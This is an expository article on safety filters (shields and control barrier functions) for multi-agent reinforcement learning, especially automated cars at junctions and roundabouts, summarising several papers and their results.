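Suppose four cars, one on each side, stop at a junction without signs or lights. Each can wait or go, and any two that go at once will collide. Of the 16 joint actions, five are safe: all four wait, or exactly one goes.

If each car has its own filter and no agreement with the others, its filter has to account for anything the other cars might do. Crossing is unsafe because another car might cross at the same time, so every filter permits only waiting. Waiting doesn't change the situation, so the filters keep reaching the same result, and the cars avoid a collision but never cross. Better training cannot help, because the filters leave the policies no other action to choose.

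*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the two-agent version of this problem and solves it with promises between agents. If one agent promises to wait, the other may go. A program generates many combinations of promises and keeps those it can prove safe. In the largest test cases, it examined up to 12,001 combinations and proved up to 390 safe. The learner then tries the proved combinations and favours those that earn the team more reward. In three of the six test environments, filters without promises could not enforce the chosen safety rule.

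For the four cars, the second car's promise could be

$$\text{wait}_2\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{crossed}_1 ,$$

which means that car 2 waits until car 1 has crossed. The symbol $\mathsf W$ stands for "weak until", and "weak" means that car 2 also keeps its promise if it waits forever because car 1 never crosses. With similar promises from cars 3 and 4, the cars can cross in order. But if car 1 breaks down or its policy prefers to wait, all four are stuck again, although every promise holds.

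This happens because the method uses a language for safety rules that can forbid bad events but cannot require that something good eventually happens. The language can require car 1 to cross within a fixed number of steps, for example ten. But a pedestrian might block the way for longer, and car 1 would then have to violate this requirement or hit the pedestrian.

Letting each car decide at random doesn't solve the problem either. If each of the four cars independently goes with probability 1/4, exactly one goes in 42 per cent of cases, but two or more go in 26 per cent. To draw lots safely, the cars would have to exchange messages before any of them moved.

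In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) measured how much a cautious filter can hold back agents that see only part of their surroundings and cannot communicate. Two or three agents had to reach their targets on a grid of 16 squares, nine of them blocked. The paper compared a cautious filter, which often made agents stay where they were, with one that permitted as many moves as the method allowed. The agents picked at random among the permitted actions.

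| Agents | Visible distance (squares) | Targets reached, no filter | Targets reached, cautious filter | Targets reached, permissive filter | Permissive filter found no safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 5% | 93% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 6% | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 27% | 5% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 1% | 53% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 3% | 1% | 26% | 41% |

Neither filter allowed a collision, whereas unfiltered pairs collided in 73 per cent of runs and unfiltered groups of three in 97 per cent. But agents were less likely to reach their targets with the cautious filter than with no filter. The permissive filter did much better as long as the agents could see far enough. When they could not, it often found no action guaranteed to be safe, even though a real car would still have to do something.

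A fixed timetable can partly replace sight. In one example, two agents that see nothing reach their targets because their filters specify which squares they may occupy after each step. Cars could use such a timetable only if they all started it at the same moment and none fell behind.

Most filters that work without messages between agents assume that all agents observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) calls this a strong assumption that most real tasks do not satisfy. At a junction, for instance, a parked lorry may hide a cyclist from one vehicle but not another.

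### Control barrier functions

The filters so far choose from short lists of actions, but steering and acceleration are continuous. A control barrier function handles continuous controls. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in safe states. If the state changes at the rate $F(x,u)$ under control $u$, then $h$ has to satisfy

$$\sup_{u}\Big[\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}F(x,u)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\Big]\ge 0 .$$

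The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$, so the inequality lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large and not at all when it is zero. The $\sup$ means that at least one available control must satisfy the inequality or come arbitrarily close. As in the projection described earlier, the filter then applies the permitted control closest to the policy's choice.

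For a car at speed $v$ that approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $g$ and can brake at $b$, a suitable function is $h=g-v^2/2b$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. With $\alpha(h)=0.5\,h$, the condition on the acceleration $a$ becomes

$$a\;\le\; b\Big(\frac{0.5\,h}{v}-1\Big).$$

A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. At 80 m from the obstacle, it may hold its speed. At 60 m it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it has to brake fully. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter always permits at least one control.

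A control barrier function is hard to find by hand for many vehicles with complicated dynamics. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) therefore train a neural network to represent the function, together with a policy that satisfies it. The network treats the agents as a graph in which each agent is linked to its neighbours. It accepts any number of neighbours, so the researchers could train it with eight agents and test it with more than 1,000. They also flew eight small drones that swapped places without colliding.

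They prove that one function of this kind can certify groups of any size, provided that it satisfies the condition. Training does not guarantee that the network satisfies it, so the trained system's safety has been measured in tests but not proved. In crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, the success rate was over 95 per cent, compared with nearly 20 per cent for an earlier version. With more complicated dynamics, it was over 55 per cent, compared with less than 10. The earlier version sometimes left agents stuck because it switched between one controller that headed for the goal and another that avoided collisions.

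### Connected cars at a roundabout

The most complete test on road traffic is in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, November 2026). The paper presents a filter, with a proof, for cars that exchange their positions, speeds and routes by radio. The researchers tested it on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction without traffic lights.

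Many existing barrier filters look only one step ahead and can therefore brake too late. Such a filter might let the distance to an obstacle shrink by at most 10 per cent in each 0.1-second step. A car at 14 m/s covers 1.4 m per step, so the filter would start braking only when the obstacle is 14 m away. But a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop, so it would still crash.

Xu and colleagues instead calculate what would happen if every car braked to a standstill along its route. Let $B(x_k)$ be the smallest margin between two cars during this imagined stop, after subtracting a required clearance of 10 cm. The filter permits a joint control only if

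$$B(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,B(x_k),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. A similar condition keeps each car inside its lane. If the margin is not negative at the start, braking fully always satisfies the condition, so the filter can never run out of safe controls.

This condition involves both cars in a pair, but each car must choose its own control without knowing the other's. The filter therefore divides the permitted shrinkage between them. Suppose the margin is 2 m and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the margin may shrink by 1 m. If one car is driving towards the other's route, it might receive 70 cm of this and the other car 30 cm. As long as the two shares add up to the whole, the cars can decide at the same moment without a conflict.

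To test the filter, Xu and colleagues deliberately used ten policies that collided often. They ran 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the junction, with 60 one-minute runs per filter. The last column gives the computing time per step, which must stay below 100 milliseconds.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee failed | Emergency manoeuvres per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their goal per second | Time |
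|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | – | 0.87 | – |
| Best filter that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
| Emergency braking whenever an action is unsafe | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| New filter, central | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
| New filter, one per car | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

Separate filters were as safe as a central one and much faster. With 20 or more cars, the central filter took longer than 100 milliseconds, while the separate filters averaged 8 milliseconds even with 50 cars. The separate filters scale well because each car has to consider only the other cars it could reach before both have stopped.

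Two other filters also avoided all collisions, but they gave each car half of the permitted shrinkage using a method that is exact only in continuous time. One lost its guarantee in 4 of the 60 runs and the other in 14, which counting only crashes would not have revealed.

The simulator moved the cars using the same equations that the proof assumes, so the tests check the program and show how well traffic flows, but they provide little evidence about whether real cars behave as modelled. The proof also covers only the instants when the filter runs, ten times a second, not the motion in between.

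The policies of Xu and colleagues became safer by training with a filter, unlike the lane-changing agents of Krasowski and colleagues, which crashed in about a quarter of scenes without theirs. With the filter off, Xu and colleagues' policies collided 0.04 times per km after this training, compared with 0.89 before. One likely reason is that the training penalised every intervention, so the policies learned to propose actions that the filter would accept.

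A barrier function can also be used to define a reward instead of a filter. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) did this for a junction with several lanes, and their policies performed better than policies trained with two hand-designed rewards. But a reward cannot guarantee safety. When Xu and colleagues based a reward on their braking calculation, the policies collided 0.05 times per km on the training map and 0.59 times per km on a new map.

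### Late messages, human drivers and other manufacturers

Xu and colleagues assume in their proof that messages arrive without delay. Suppose a car sends its position while driving at 14 m/s, then accelerates at 3 m/s², and the message arrives 0.2 seconds late. If the receiver treats the message as current, its predicted stopping point for the car will be about 4.3 m short of the true one. Correcting for the delay by assuming constant speed reduces the error to about 1.5 m, which is still far more than the 10 cm clearance. A designer can add this distance to every gap, but the wider gaps take up some of the road space that communication was supposed to save.

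Xu and colleagues compared their filtered policies with 1,264 recorded cars and vans on the same roundabout. The policies had no collisions over 115 km and reduced the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mostly by entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers entered ahead of an approaching car half the time when it would arrive in 3.89 seconds, while the policies did so when it would arrive in 1.39 seconds. Because the policies replaced every human driver, the comparison did not test them among human drivers, who send no messages and have no filter.

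The filter does not account for right of way. In one example, a vehicle driven by a policy enters the roundabout just ahead of a car already on it, and that car has to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. This is safe if that car has the same filter, but a human driver might brake too late.

A filter could treat human-driven cars as able to make any legal move, as Krasowski and colleagues do for a single car. But the controlled car could then no longer count on the other car to slow down and would often have to wait for a larger gap. The filter would also have to distinguish human-driven cars from cooperating ones. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier learned barrier function that could not tell cooperating agents from other moving objects. Treating everything as uncooperative makes such a function too cautious, while treating everything as cooperative can cause collisions. Xu and colleagues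 leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

Even if every car had a filter, cars from different manufacturers might not be safe together. The proof requires all cars to use the same value of $\lambda$ and shares that add up to one. Suppose the margin is 2 m and $\lambda$ is 1, so the cars may use the whole margin. If one manufacturer's rule gives its car 70 per cent and another's gives its car 50 per cent, together they may use 2.4 m. That exceeds the margin by 40 cm, and the required clearance covers only 10 cm of the excess.

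Filters that work without messages have the same problem in a more basic form. The program by Melcer and colleagues starts from an arbitrary safe action and goes through the others in an arbitrary order, so it can produce different filters from the same model. At the narrow gap, one manufacturer's version might give the right of way to the car from the north and another's to the car from the south. Each version is provably safe if both cars use it. But if the northern car uses the first version and the southern car uses the second, both may enter the gap and collide. Manufacturers would have to agree on a single version, and could not safely update it in some cars before others.
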